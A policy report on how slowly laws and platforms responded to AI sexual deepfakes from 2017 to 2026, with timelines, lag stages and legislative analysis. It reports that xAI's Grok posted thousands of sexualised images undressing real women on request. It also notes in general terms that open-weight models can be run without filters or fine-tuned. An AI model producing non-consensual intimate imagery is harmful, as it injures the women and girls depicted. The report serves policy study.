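# The Slow Response to Sexual Deepfakes as a Forecast for Dangerous Misuse of AI Models

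## What sexual deepfakes are and what "response lag" measures

A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. It is a form of non-consensual intimate imagery, which also includes real photographs that a former partner or a hacker shares without permission. People faked nudes by hand, with Photoshop and other tools, long before deepfakes. AI reduced the skill and time required, so more people could make these images and more people could be targeted.

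Sexual deepfakes came to public notice in December 2017, and the first US federal law to address them, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, dates from May 2025. Past delays like this are one of the few things anyone can measure when guessing how fast governments will act on other ways people could misuse AI, such as for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### From face-swaps to a single photo

In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performer's face with a celebrity's. The first detailed report, *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 2017), appeared on 11 December and described a video with the face of the actor Gal Gadot. A believable swap then took hundreds of images of the target and days of computing, so in practice the targets were famous. By mid-January 2018, according to Vice's *Deepfakes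 Were Created as a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, Reddit users had built a user-friendly application that ran the software for them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that their forum had more than 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it that February, and that many members moved to a dedicated site that stayed up until 2025.

On 23 June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, a program that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a picture of her naked. Vice reporters installed it for *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman With a Single Click* and found that it needed no technical expertise. Its maker said it took 30 seconds to process a photo on a normal computer. It worked only on women, because he had trained it on more than 10,000 nude photos of women. He told the reporters he had wondered whether it could hurt someone,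 and had reasoned that "If I don't do it, someone else will do it in a year."

DeepNude's creator withdrew the app on 27 June 2019, the day after a news report on it. It had been online for four days. "The probability that people will misuse it is too high," he said in a statement quoted in BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a campaign group against image-based abuse, objected in AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) that people already had the app and would keep using it. Six years later, *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) still listed DeepNude among the open-source models behind nearly 200 "nudifying" programs.

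DeepNude and the face-swappers were small, specialised tools. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released on 22 August 2022, was a general image model that drew pictures, including pictures of people, from written descriptions. Other companies already had such models, but Stability AI "released the whole thing", as Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. Anyone could download it, and according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022), it ran on most recent consumer hardware.

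Nudify services, the apps and websites that alter a photo of a clothed person so that they appear naked, grew into an industry over the same period. The user uploads a picture, such as one from a yearbook or social media account, and gets the result within minutes. The research firm Graphika, cited by Ding and colleagues, counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 of these services in September 2023. The models these services use are mostly unknown because the operators do not disclose them, so nobody can say how much of this trade depends on Stable Diffusion. By the end of 2025, people could make such images without a specialised service. Users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, xAI's Grok, to undress women in photos, and it posted thousands of sexualised images in public replies.

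### Why a developer cannot recall an open-weight model

Training an AI model sets its weights (or parameters), a very large collection of numbers that determine what the model produces. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so every request passes through the company, which can log it, refuse it, close the customer's account or quickly change the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and loses all of these controls. Copies run on users' own machines and send nothing back, so the developer can't monitor their use, and they keep working even if the developer deletes the original file.

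Built-in safeguards do not solve the problem, because a person who controls the machine can run the model without its filter. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on new pictures, to do something its developer never intended. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) conclude in *Deepfakes on Demand* that fine-tuning works too well for the developers of open models to rule out deepfakes.

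They also found 34,439 image-model variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share such models. Nearly all were made to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person, and users downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Neither figure is a count of sexual deepfakes. Only 14.5% of the variants were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". But the site prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason not to disclose a model's sexual purpose. The true sexual share is therefore higher than the tags show, and no one can count the images because they are made on private computers.

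When Civitai banned AI models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another hosting site. The ban didn't affect copies that people had already saved.

Closed models can be unsafe too. Grok is closed, and at its peak it generated over 6,700 such images an hour. Because the model is closed, X could restrict access to it, and on 9 January 2026 it limited the chatbot's image replies to paying subscribers. But journalists found that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and mobile app.

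### Who the images harm

The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. Of the roughly 2,000 deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 96% depicted women, as did 97 of the 100 most popular on Civitai. They cite an estimate of 99% for all sexual deepfakes. Victims no longer have to be famous or adult. One "celebrity" in their data had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. In surveys they cite, 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had "experienced" one, which may include having only seen it. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, found tens of thousands of these images depicting 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women.

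Ding and Suresh argue that sexual deepfakes can cause distress, damage to reputation, lost money and broken relationships even when every viewer knows that the picture is false. A label, such as the "FAKE" stamp that DeepNude's paid version put in the corner of each picture, therefore does not prevent the harm. They point to a study of public attitudes in which labelling the videos as fictional did not make people think them less wrong. Many victims withdraw from online life altogether. Watermarks and detection tools address political disinformation, where the damage depends on people being fooled, but they do much less for a schoolgirl whose classmates all know that the image is fake.

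### Response lag and its five stages

Response lag is the time between a stated start event, such as the first misuse, and a stated stop event, such as a law in force. The idea is older than AI. Economists have long worried that government help against a recession arrives after the recession is over, and they divided the delay into parts to see where the time went. Okun (1972), in *Fiscal-Monetary Activism*, quotes Milton Friedman's three parts, which run from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?* uses two, an "inside lag" between a shock and the policy response and an "outside lag" between the policy and its effect. Lumen Learning's textbook section *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal & Monetary Policy* divides the delay into recognition, legislative, implementation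 and impact lags.

A tax cut works once the money reaches people's pay cheques, but rules against misuse need one more stage, because a prohibition may do nothing until somebody enforces it.

| Stage | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition lag | the misuse begins | decision-makers treat the harm as a problem they must act on |
| Legislative lag | decision-makers recognise the problem | they adopt a rule |
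| Implementation lag | they adopt the rule | the rule's duties apply |
| Enforcement lag | the duties apply | authorities impose the first real sanctions |
| Effect lag | the duties apply | the harm measurably falls, if it does |

The first two stages make up the inside lag and the other three the outside lag. The last two stages are timed from the same starting point because companies sometimes comply before any authority has punished anyone. Recognition is the hardest stage to assign a date. Members of Congress introduced a DEEPFAKES Accountability Act in June 2019, but that shows only that the bill's sponsors saw a problem, not that Congress had decided it had to act.

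The length of a response lag depends on which events mark its start and end. Measured from the report of December 2017, the lag was two months to Reddit's ban on the forum, seven years and five months to the signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a year longer to the date when platforms had to remove reported images. Measured from the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the lag to the signing was two years and nine months. Someone who prefers the 2022 start can argue that only then did the abuse become easy enough to reach anybody. The reply is that women were already being hurt in 2017, and that the lag should include any time a government chose to wait for the abuse to become easier.

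### The pacing problem and the dilemma of control

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for technology moving faster than governance and regulation (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, ASU News, 2018). His example in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (Carnegie Council, 2021) is nanotechnology. Fifteen years after he sat in discussions where some people insisted on binding law, the United States still had no statute specific to it. He recommends "soft law" in the meantime, such as codes of conduct and private standards, but he reports that about two-thirds of the 634 soft-law programmes for AI that he and a colleague collected had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised.

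David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had described a related trap in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats this "dilemma of control" as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two seem distinct. Marchant's problem is one of relative speed, so a faster legislature would ease it, whereas even a fast legislature would face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not yet know what to forbid. Later, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, it would face people and institutions with an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

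Sexual deepfakes fit only half of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on and the technology is hard to control once it is entrenched. Published weights are about as entrenched as a technology can get. But nobody had to foresee the harm, because the abuse was the first thing the public learned about the technology, though people in 2017 could reasonably have missed its scale. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, which includes ways around it, such as keeping options open and favouring decisions that people can later correct. Publishing a model's weights closes off options and can't be corrected later.

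### The forecasting question

If it took years to get from the first sexual deepfakes to binding rules, should we expect a similar wait once people start using AI for serious cyberattacks or to help make biological weapons? Two first reactions lead to opposite answers.

One reaction to the slow response is that society waits for victims before it acts. On this view the delay was ordinary, and it will recur with harms that are far worse on the first day. The other reaction is that governments handle security threats differently from the abuse of women, so the delay mainly reflects whose harm it was. The 2019 report on DeepNude gives the second reaction some support. It complained that politicians and the media had concentrated on deepfakes as a disinformation tool and neglected women, the main targets. But this is evidence about attention, and a security threat that gets attention is still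 several stages away from a rule in force.

The first reaction also has a problem, because sexual deepfakes had victims from the start, including some of the most famous women in the world, and the federal law still took more than seven years. Waiting for victims therefore can't fully explain the delay, unless the victims also have to be numerous or of a kind that legislators worry about. The disagreement is about which stage took up the time. If it was recognition, and recognition was slow because the victims were women, the delay may be a poor guide to the response to an attack on a power grid. If it was drafting, passing and enforcing the rules, a law against AI-enabled cyberattacks would have to go through those stages too.

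## How long the response took, 2017 to 2026

Forty-six days after the first public report of sexual deepfakes, the chat service Discord closed a group that was sharing them. The European Union's ban on nudify services began to apply on 2 December 2026, almost nine years after that report. The length of the delay therefore depends on whose response counts and what kind of action counts as a response.

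The table shows how long the main responses took, measured from 11 December 2017, when Cole's article appeared, and from 22 August 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. All but the first two durations are rounded to the nearest month.

| Event | Date | Time since the first report (December 2017) | Time since Stable Diffusion (August 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord closes a deepfake group | 26 January 2018 | 46 days | before the release |
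| Reddit bans its deepfake forum | 7 February 2018 | 58 days | before the release |
| Virginia's governor signs the first US state law | 18 March 2019 | 1 year 3 months | before the release |
| California's governor signs a law letting victims sue | 3 October 2019 | 1 year 10 months | before the release |
| South Korea's criminal offence takes effect | 25 June 2020 | 2 years 6 months | before the release |
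| Sharing offence takes effect in England and Wales | 31 January 2024 | 6 years 2 months | 1 year 5 months |
| Australia's parliament passes a federal offence | 21 August 2024 | 6 years 8 months | 2 years |
| US president signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act | 19 May 2025 | 7 years 5 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Creation offence for England and Wales becomes law | 19 June 2025 | 7 years 6 months | 2 years 10 months |
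| First conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | by 8 April 2026 | 8 years 4 months | 3 years 8 months |
| US platforms' removal duty begins | 19 May 2026 | 8 years 5 months | 3 years 9 months |
| First domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | 9 June 2026 | 8 years 6 months | 3 years 10 months |
| Apple revises its App Store rules | 16 October 2026 | 8 years 10 months | 4 years 2 months |
| EU ban begins to apply | 2 December 2026 | 9 years | 4 years 3 months |

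### What lies behind the dates

The platforms that moved first already had rules they could apply. Sophos News (2018) reported on 30 January that Discord had shut down the group the previous Friday under its policy against revenge porn, after a query from Business Insider. Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter banned the videos at about the same time, and Reddit, where the trend had started, was the last of the five to act. *Deepfake porn videos banned by Reddit, Twitter, Pornhub*, from Naked Security, presents Reddit's new wording as a clarification that its existing ban on "involuntary pornography" covered fakes.

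The figure of 58 days understates how slow Reddit was to respond, because it covers only the AI version of an older practice. According to VICE's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), the same policy change closed forums where users had for years shared Photoshopped pictures of celebrities' faces on porn performers' bodies.

Sources also disagree about the start date. Timothy Anderson, of Stanford University's electrical engineering department, says the Reddit forum was created on 2 November 2017, but VICE reported that fans set it up in the weeks after its reporter found the original poster in December. Counting from Anderson's date would lengthen Reddit's response time from 58 days to 97. The extra 39 days would make little difference to the seven years and five months the federal law took.

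Virginia's governor signed the Virginia General Assembly's *HB 2678* (2019) on 18 March 2019, and it took effect on 1 July. It widened an offence the state had created in 2014 (Code of Virginia, *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty*, legislative history). The California Legislature's *AB 602* (2019), which created a right to sue but no crime, took effect on 1 January 2020 (Mirell and Geller, 2019, *Tracking Early State Legislative Efforts To Curb Deepfakes*). South Korea's Cabinet approved the country's deepfake offence on 17 March 2020, a little over three months before it took effect (Oh, *Face Synthesis 'Deepfake' Video Crimes Punishable by Up to 5 Years Imprisonment*).

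England and Wales legislated in two steps. The Online Safety Act's offence covered sharing intimate images, including faked ones, but did not fully cover making them (Novasia, *In the Age of AI Deepfake Crisis in South Korea*). The Data (Use and Access) Act added a creation offence a month after the US federal law. The Australian date comes from Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Offence of Producing or Distributing Deepfake Porn Without Consent in NSW*.

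The TAKE IT DOWN Act takes up four rows because its parts began at different times. The criminal ban on publishing sexual deepfakes took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for the duty to remove reported images within 48 hours. *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, 2026) reported the first conviction, a guilty plea, on 8 April 2026. *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey) dates the domain seizure to 9 June, the day before a French arrest in the same case.

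Apple's entry is the hardest to classify. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) and *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) both date the revised guidelines to 16 October 2026, but Apple presents them as a clearer statement of old rules. In its notice, which appears in the developer news feed headed *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, Apple says that pornographic apps, including nudify apps, have "long" been prohibited.

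Rijo found that the notice differs from the guidelines. The notice lists non-consensual intimate imagery among the content that apps must "proactively prevent and remove". The guideline lists it as one of the "challenges" of user-made content, though it makes developers responsible for removing whatever breaks the rules. If the ban really was old, most of Apple's delay was in enforcing it. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had found dozens of nudify apps in the store in January 2026, as Mendes recalls, and reported in April that the store's search suggestions and advertisements were steering users to such apps.

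### What each starting point assumes

Counting from December 2017 assumes that the abuse was a reason to act as soon as it became public. If the laws of 2024 to 2026 instead responded to a newer problem, image generation that anyone could run at home, it makes more sense to count from August 2022. By that count, the federal criminal law took under three years and the EU ban a little over four, which is ordinary for a national legislature and a bloc of 27 countries.

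The timing of US state laws gives the later date some support. MultiState's tracker, *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026), lists two states that acted in 2019, two more in 2021 and five in 2023. In 2024, lawmakers in 22 states passed 29 such laws. If the celebrity videos of 2017 had been enough to move most legislators, most of these laws should have come sooner.

Researchers cited in MultiState's *States Address the Alarming Proliferation of Nonconsensual Sexual Deepfakes* counted 113,000 deepfakes uploaded to 35 websites in the first nine months of 2023, 54% more than in all of 2022. The count doesn't separate the deepfakes by the software used to make them, so it can't show that Stable Diffusion caused the rise.

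Counting from Stable Diffusion's release in 2022 would also give negative delays for the five responses in the table that came earlier, including about minus three years for Virginia. Leaving those five out would remove every fast responder. Legislators could have seen where the technology was going before 2022, since DeepNude appeared in 2019. The 2022 start is useful for the narrower question of how quickly the remaining legislatures acted once image generation became cheap and general.

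Some rules came before the misuse. The Australian state of New South Wales passed its *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Images) Act 2017* in June 2017, and the act was fully in force by 25 August, more than three months before Cole's article. It made distributing an intimate image without consent a crime, with up to three years in prison. Its definition of an intimate image included pictures "altered" to make a person seem naked or engaged in a private act, so the law covered face-swapped pornography before the public had heard of it.

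The same law covered recording, distributing and threatening to do either, but it did not cover making a fake and keeping it. The New South Wales *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Image and Audio Material) Act 2025* created offences for altering images and for producing wholly generated ones. Those offences took effect on 16 February 2026, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Deepfake Image and Audio-Based Intimate Image Offences in New South Wales*. The state's response lag was therefore nil for sharing a face-swap but more than eight years for making one.

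### Which stages took the time

This section first divides the response time at the date of adoption, which is the easiest date to establish. The time before adoption combines recognition and legislative lag, and the time after it is implementation lag.

| Rule | First report to adoption | Adoption to application |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 1 year 3 months | 3 months |
| California | 1 year 10 months | 3 months |
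| South Korea | 2 years 3 months | 3 months |
| US federal crime | 7 years 5 months | none |
| US platform removal duty | 7 years 5 months | 1 year |

Nearly all the delay came before jurisdictions adopted a rule, as did nearly all the difference between fast and slow jurisdictions. The EU fits this pattern even without an exact adoption date for its ban on nudify services. The AI Act of June 2024 did not include the ban, which the EU added by amendment, so at least six and a half of the nine years had passed before adoption.

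Virginia's legislative record shows how long each stage of its response took. The bill entered the House of Delegates on 14 January 2019, 399 days after Cole's article. The governor signed it 63 days later, and it took effect 105 days after that. If the bill's introduction marks the end of the recognition stage, recognition took 70% of the total time and the legislative stage took 11%. Recognition must have come somewhat earlier, since someone had to draft the bill, but it would still be the longest stage even if drafting took a few months.

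Congress's response is harder to divide into recognition and lawmaking, because the date when Congress recognised the problem is disputable. If the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act of June 2019 counts as recognition, recognition took a year and a half and lawmaking took almost six years. If Congress recognised the problem only in 2024, when the states were passing laws in large numbers, recognition took at least six years and lawmaking less than a year and a half. The later date fits the definition of recognition lag better, since the 2019 bill never reached a vote. The choice of date determines whether most of the delay is attributed to slow recognition or slow lawmaking, which matters more for a forecast than the total does.

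Enforcement of the federal crime was quick by comparison. The first conviction came less than eleven months after the president signed the Act, and the offence, investigation, charge and plea all had to happen in that time. Of the period from Cole's article to that conviction, 89% passed before the signing.

The domain seizure came three weeks after the platforms' removal duty began, but the warrant was for the crime of publishing sexual deepfakes, so it doesn't show how fast anyone enforced the duty. For the crime, the gap between the law's signing and the seizure was just under 13 months.

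South Korean police recorded 228 cases in 2021, the first full year of the new offence, according to NRC, a council that oversees government-funded research institutes. Police record a case before any sanction is imposed, and investigators stopped work on 66 of the 228.

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps has only just started to apply. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* sets out fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the first day, the Commission requested information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Its draft guidelines on interpreting the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies must comply for at least five weeks before they can read a final version.

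No date in the first table marks the end of the fifth stage, effect lag.

Measuring a country's response time by its first law also leaves out later fixes. Asia Economy's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials* reports that South Korea's Cabinet approved penalties for possessing sexual deepfakes on 10 October 2024. That was more than four years after the country's first deepfake offence took effect. Virginia amended its offence again in 2024.

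### What "seven years" describes

"Seven years" fits the time from the first report to the US federal crime. By coincidence, it also fits the time from the release of DeepNude on 23 June 2019 to the start of the EU ban, as both intervals are seven years and five months. The EU ban targets tools that generate such images, including those that undress people in photos, so the first well-known tool of that kind is arguably a fairer starting point than the first face-swap.

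Some governments and platforms did act during those seven years. By the time the president signed the federal law, at least 22 states had passed laws of their own. South Korea, Australia, and England and Wales had criminal offences, and the large platforms had banned the material since early 2018. Before the federal law, the United States had no crime that applied in every state and no duty that applied to every platform.

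Virginia's fifteen months would be an equally misleading summary, because the first of fifty state legislatures to act is likely to be early. The typical state took more than six years to pass a law directly targeting sexual deepfakes, which is much closer to Congress than to Virginia. Only nine states had such a law six years after the first report, and MultiState puts the number above half by 2026. These figures probably overstate the gap in protection a little, because most states already had laws against distributing non-consensual pornographic images, and some people argued that many of these were broad enough to cover deepfakes.

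Rules against individuals came much sooner than rules against the businesses involved. The first laws in Virginia, California and South Korea applied to the person who made or spread an image, and Virginia's offence expressly exempts internet providers for content that somebody else supplies. The federal removal duty took eight years and five months to reach US platforms, and the EU's ban on the tools themselves took nine years. Someone who maliciously posted a sexual deepfake in Virginia could face a criminal charge from July 2019, but a company could sell software for making such images in the EU without breaching the AI Act until December 2026.

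## Why lawmaking took years

The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate by unanimous consent, according to *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025), an article from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. With so little opposition, winning support is unlikely to have taken seven years, so most of the delay must have come from whatever kept the question from reaching a vote.

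There are six usual explanations for the delay: old laws that assumed images were real photographs, a preoccupation with election deepfakes, the limited political influence of victims, who were mostly women, legal protection for platforms, disputes over free speech and drafting, and easy-to-use tools that arrived only after 2022. Other countries help test these explanations, because some passed laws faster despite facing the same obstacle, while others were no faster without it.

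### From three state laws to a federal crime

Laws against sharing real intimate images spread slowly too. In The Markup's *With AI, Anyone Can Be a Victim of Nonconsensual Porn*, Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer for victims, recalled that ten years earlier only three states had outlawed sharing such images without consent, usually called "revenge porn". By the time she spoke, early in 2024, 48 had. Congress was slower still, so whatever held it back was not specific to AI. The SHIELD Act, introduced in 2019 to make the practice a federal crime, had not passed when the TAKE IT DOWN Act did in 2025. Congress gave victims a right to sue over real images in 2022, but there was no general federal crime until the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers both real and fake images.

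The change followed incidents in schools and one involving a celebrity. In 2023 more than two dozen students at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that naked pictures of them were circulating among their peers. The school said other students had made the pictures with AI. Girls in Washington State and Canada reported similar cases. Goldberg's firm had been seeing deepfake victims for about five years, most of them celebrities, but now, she said, it was "children doing it to children". Then, in January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. One image on X drew 47 million views before the platform suspended the account that had posted it. The Swift case is a good example of what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible incident that moves a problem up the agenda.

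The same month, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it. LeoDex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law* reports that the bill had to go through the Senate again in January 2026. The bill had public support, with 85% of likely voters backing it in a Data for Progress poll, though 22% of men under 45 were opposed.

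Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were more successful with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which they introduced in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the Congress ended before the House voted. The next Congress passed it on 28 April 2025. The president signed it just under 16 months after the Swift images, which had appeared six years and a month after Cole's article.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning deepfakes (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the victim is a minor, they must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to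 arouse someone (Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy, *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*), and the maximum is three years. The Act also makes it a crime to threaten to publish such an image, but not to make a deepfake of an adult and keep it.

Platforms have a separate duty to give people a way to report an intimate image and to remove it within 48 hours of the report. They must also take steps to delete duplicates (Free Speech Center, *Take It Down Act, addressing nonconsensual deepfakes and revenge porn, passes*). The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, enforces this duty, and Congress gave companies a year to build the necessary systems. The law defines a covered platform as a site or app that "serves the public" and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content" (Nelson Mullins, 2025). A nudify service that only returns a picture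 to its customer does not obviously fit that definition, so Congress left most of the toolmakers alone.

### Laws written for real photographs

Most states had a revenge porn law before they had a deepfake law, and many of the older laws did not cover fakes. In Indiana, for example, Republican state representative Sharon Negele heard that high school students had circulated deepfakes of a teacher, and was surprised to find that prosecutors could not charge the students under the existing law. She wrote the bill that extended the law to deepfakes. AI Together's *What to Know about the Take It Down Act* quotes a tally in which nearly all states had outlawed revenge porn but only 20 had laws that explicitly covered deepfakes.

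The gap was easy to close. Virginia did it in about two months by adding "falsely created" images to an existing offence, and New South Wales had covered altered images in 2017, before deepfakes were widely known. So the old wording explains why a prosecutor in 2018 had nothing to charge, but not why a legislature that could add a few words waited until 2024. The old wording may have contributed to the delay indirectly, because a legislator who has already voted for a revenge porn law can easily believe that the matter is settled. Negele's surprise suggests this, though she is only one legislator.

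### Elections got the attention

Williams (2023) argues in *Exploring Legal Approaches to Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography* that politicians and journalists focused on the wrong deepfakes. Her main example is an altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, which went viral in May 2019. Headlines about the 2020 election followed, and Representative Adam Schiff warned at a House Intelligence Committee hearing that the technology could disrupt entire campaigns. A 2019 study by the research firm Deeptrace found that about 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic.

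Her headlines and hearing are good evidence of what people were discussing in 2019, but they are weaker as an explanation of what legislatures passed. If elections had crowded out sexual abuse, there should be many more laws on election deepfakes than on sexual ones. The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025) cites the advocacy group Public Citizen, which counted at least 22 states with some ban on election deepfakes by April 2025. But legislatures in 22 states passed laws on sexual deepfakes in 2024 alone. Minnesota enacted its election law in May 2023 and is also on The Markup's list of states that had recently criminalised sexual deepfakes. Despite its worry about campaigns, Congress had passed no law against election deepfakes when it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

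The preoccupation with elections may have delayed recognition of the problem between 2019 and 2022, but nothing suggests that it took time legislators would otherwise have spent on sexual deepfakes.

### Whether anyone listened to women

Goldberg remembers that in the first debates about revenge porn, people blamed the victims, calling them stupid for sharing a picture or perverted for taking it. Deepfakes removed that excuse for blaming victims, since "the only thing they did was have a body", and she thinks this made the public more willing to legislate. But if blame had been the main obstacle, deepfake laws should have spread quickly from the start, yet only nine states had one by the end of 2023.

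Better evidence comes from Amanda Manyame, an adviser at the women's rights organisation Equality Now, who points out that many companies and regulators already respond quickly to inappropriate images of children. The platforms and the technical task are the same, so the slower response to images of adult women looks like a choice. The comparison is imperfect, because child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere and companies that leave it up risk prosecution. But legislators also wrote those laws, and did so before they acted on sexual deepfakes of adults.

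Williams names Taylor Swift among the earliest victims, in the first wave of deepfakes that Cole reported. Those videos prompted no federal statute, but the images of her that spread in 2024 prompted a Senate bill within the month. Her sex cannot explain the difference, since she was the victim both times. By 2024 the audience had grown from a Reddit forum to a post with tens of millions of views, and schoolgirls were also being targeted.

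Women who testified could be very persuasive. In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they had known and trusted had used AI to undress them in photographs. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had done the same to more than 80 others. The governor signed a ban 77 days after the hearing, and only one of 198 legislators had voted against it.

It therefore seems plausible that the subject needed such a large scandal to reach the agenda because women's complaints were not taken seriously enough, but this seems a poor explanation for what happened afterwards. Nobody has properly tested the idea, which would require a comparable harm that fell mostly on men.

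### The shield for platforms

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online companies from liability for what their users post. States cannot override it, so any requirement that platforms remove images had to wait for Congress. X cited Section 230 as recently as April 2025, in its lawsuit against Minnesota's election law.

This explains the lack of a removal duty but not the lack of a criminal offence. Section 230 never protected the person who makes or posts an image, and it leaves federal criminal law untouched. The industry also didn't oppose a removal duty to the end. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog that is hostile to the Act, complains of "overwhelming (and shortsighted) support from the tech industry", and Microsoft was among more than 100 organisations that endorsed the bill. But support in 2025 is weak evidence of how companies would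 have received such a duty in 2019.

England and Wales did not have Section 230, yet their offence of sharing sexual deepfakes took effect only 15 months before the American one. Australia, also without Section 230, was nine months ahead of the United States. Those gaps are a rough upper limit on how much of the American delay Section 230 could have caused, at least for the criminal offence.

### Free speech and drafting

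The same comparison limits how much of the delay the First Amendment can explain, because neither country has it. American law has been unusually protective of speech. Williams cites the law professor Danielle Citron, who notes that deepfakes have historically counted as "artistic expression", and reports that others have likened them to fan fiction. Mary Anne Franks, another law professor, argues that failing to regulate them does more damage to free speech, because it silences the people depicted. Even in 2025, critics called the TAKE IT DOWN Act too broad and a path to censorship, while *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the images have "little, if any, expressive value". Only two House members voted against the bill, so that dispute cannot have been what delayed it.

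The dispute did shape what legislators wrote. Early American laws were narrow, and most of the later ones are wider.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2019 | individuals | sharing | the sharer must intend to coerce, harass or intimidate |
| California, 2019 | individuals | sharing | victims can sue, but there is no crime |
| South Korea, 2020 | individuals | making and distributing | none based on malice |
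| England and Wales, 2024 and 2025 | individuals | sharing, then also creating | the basic sharing offence needs no intent to distress |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | individuals and platforms | publishing, and failing to remove within 48 hours | does not cover making an image |
| Minnesota, 2026 | website operators and developers | letting users "nudify" a photo | the result must look real |
| European Union, 2026 | providers and professional users of AI systems | supplying or using systems for this purpose, or supplying them without safeguards | consent, and adequate safeguards |

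Narrow wording caused further delay. Williams points out that Virginia's law requires malice, but people mostly make these images for their own gratification, so a defendant can say he acted out of admiration. She also warned in May 2023 that the British bill would still let people create the images privately, and Parliament took two more years to fix that.

Minnesota's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, shows the opposite risk. It bars operators and developers from letting anyone use their tools to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original photo did not show. The ban applies only if the result is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the body part is that person's. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, fines run up to $500,000 each time a deepfake is accessed, and the body parts covered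 include the groin, the inner thigh and the breast "of a human being".

xAI, the maker of Grok, sued five days before the law took effect. It concedes that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping fake nudes of real people. Its complaint is that the law also catches shirtless men, swimwear and satire, such as an AI image of two well-known governors as sumo wrestlers. It objects as well that a company is liable even if it prohibits nudification and enforces the prohibition, and that the law has no exception for people who consent.

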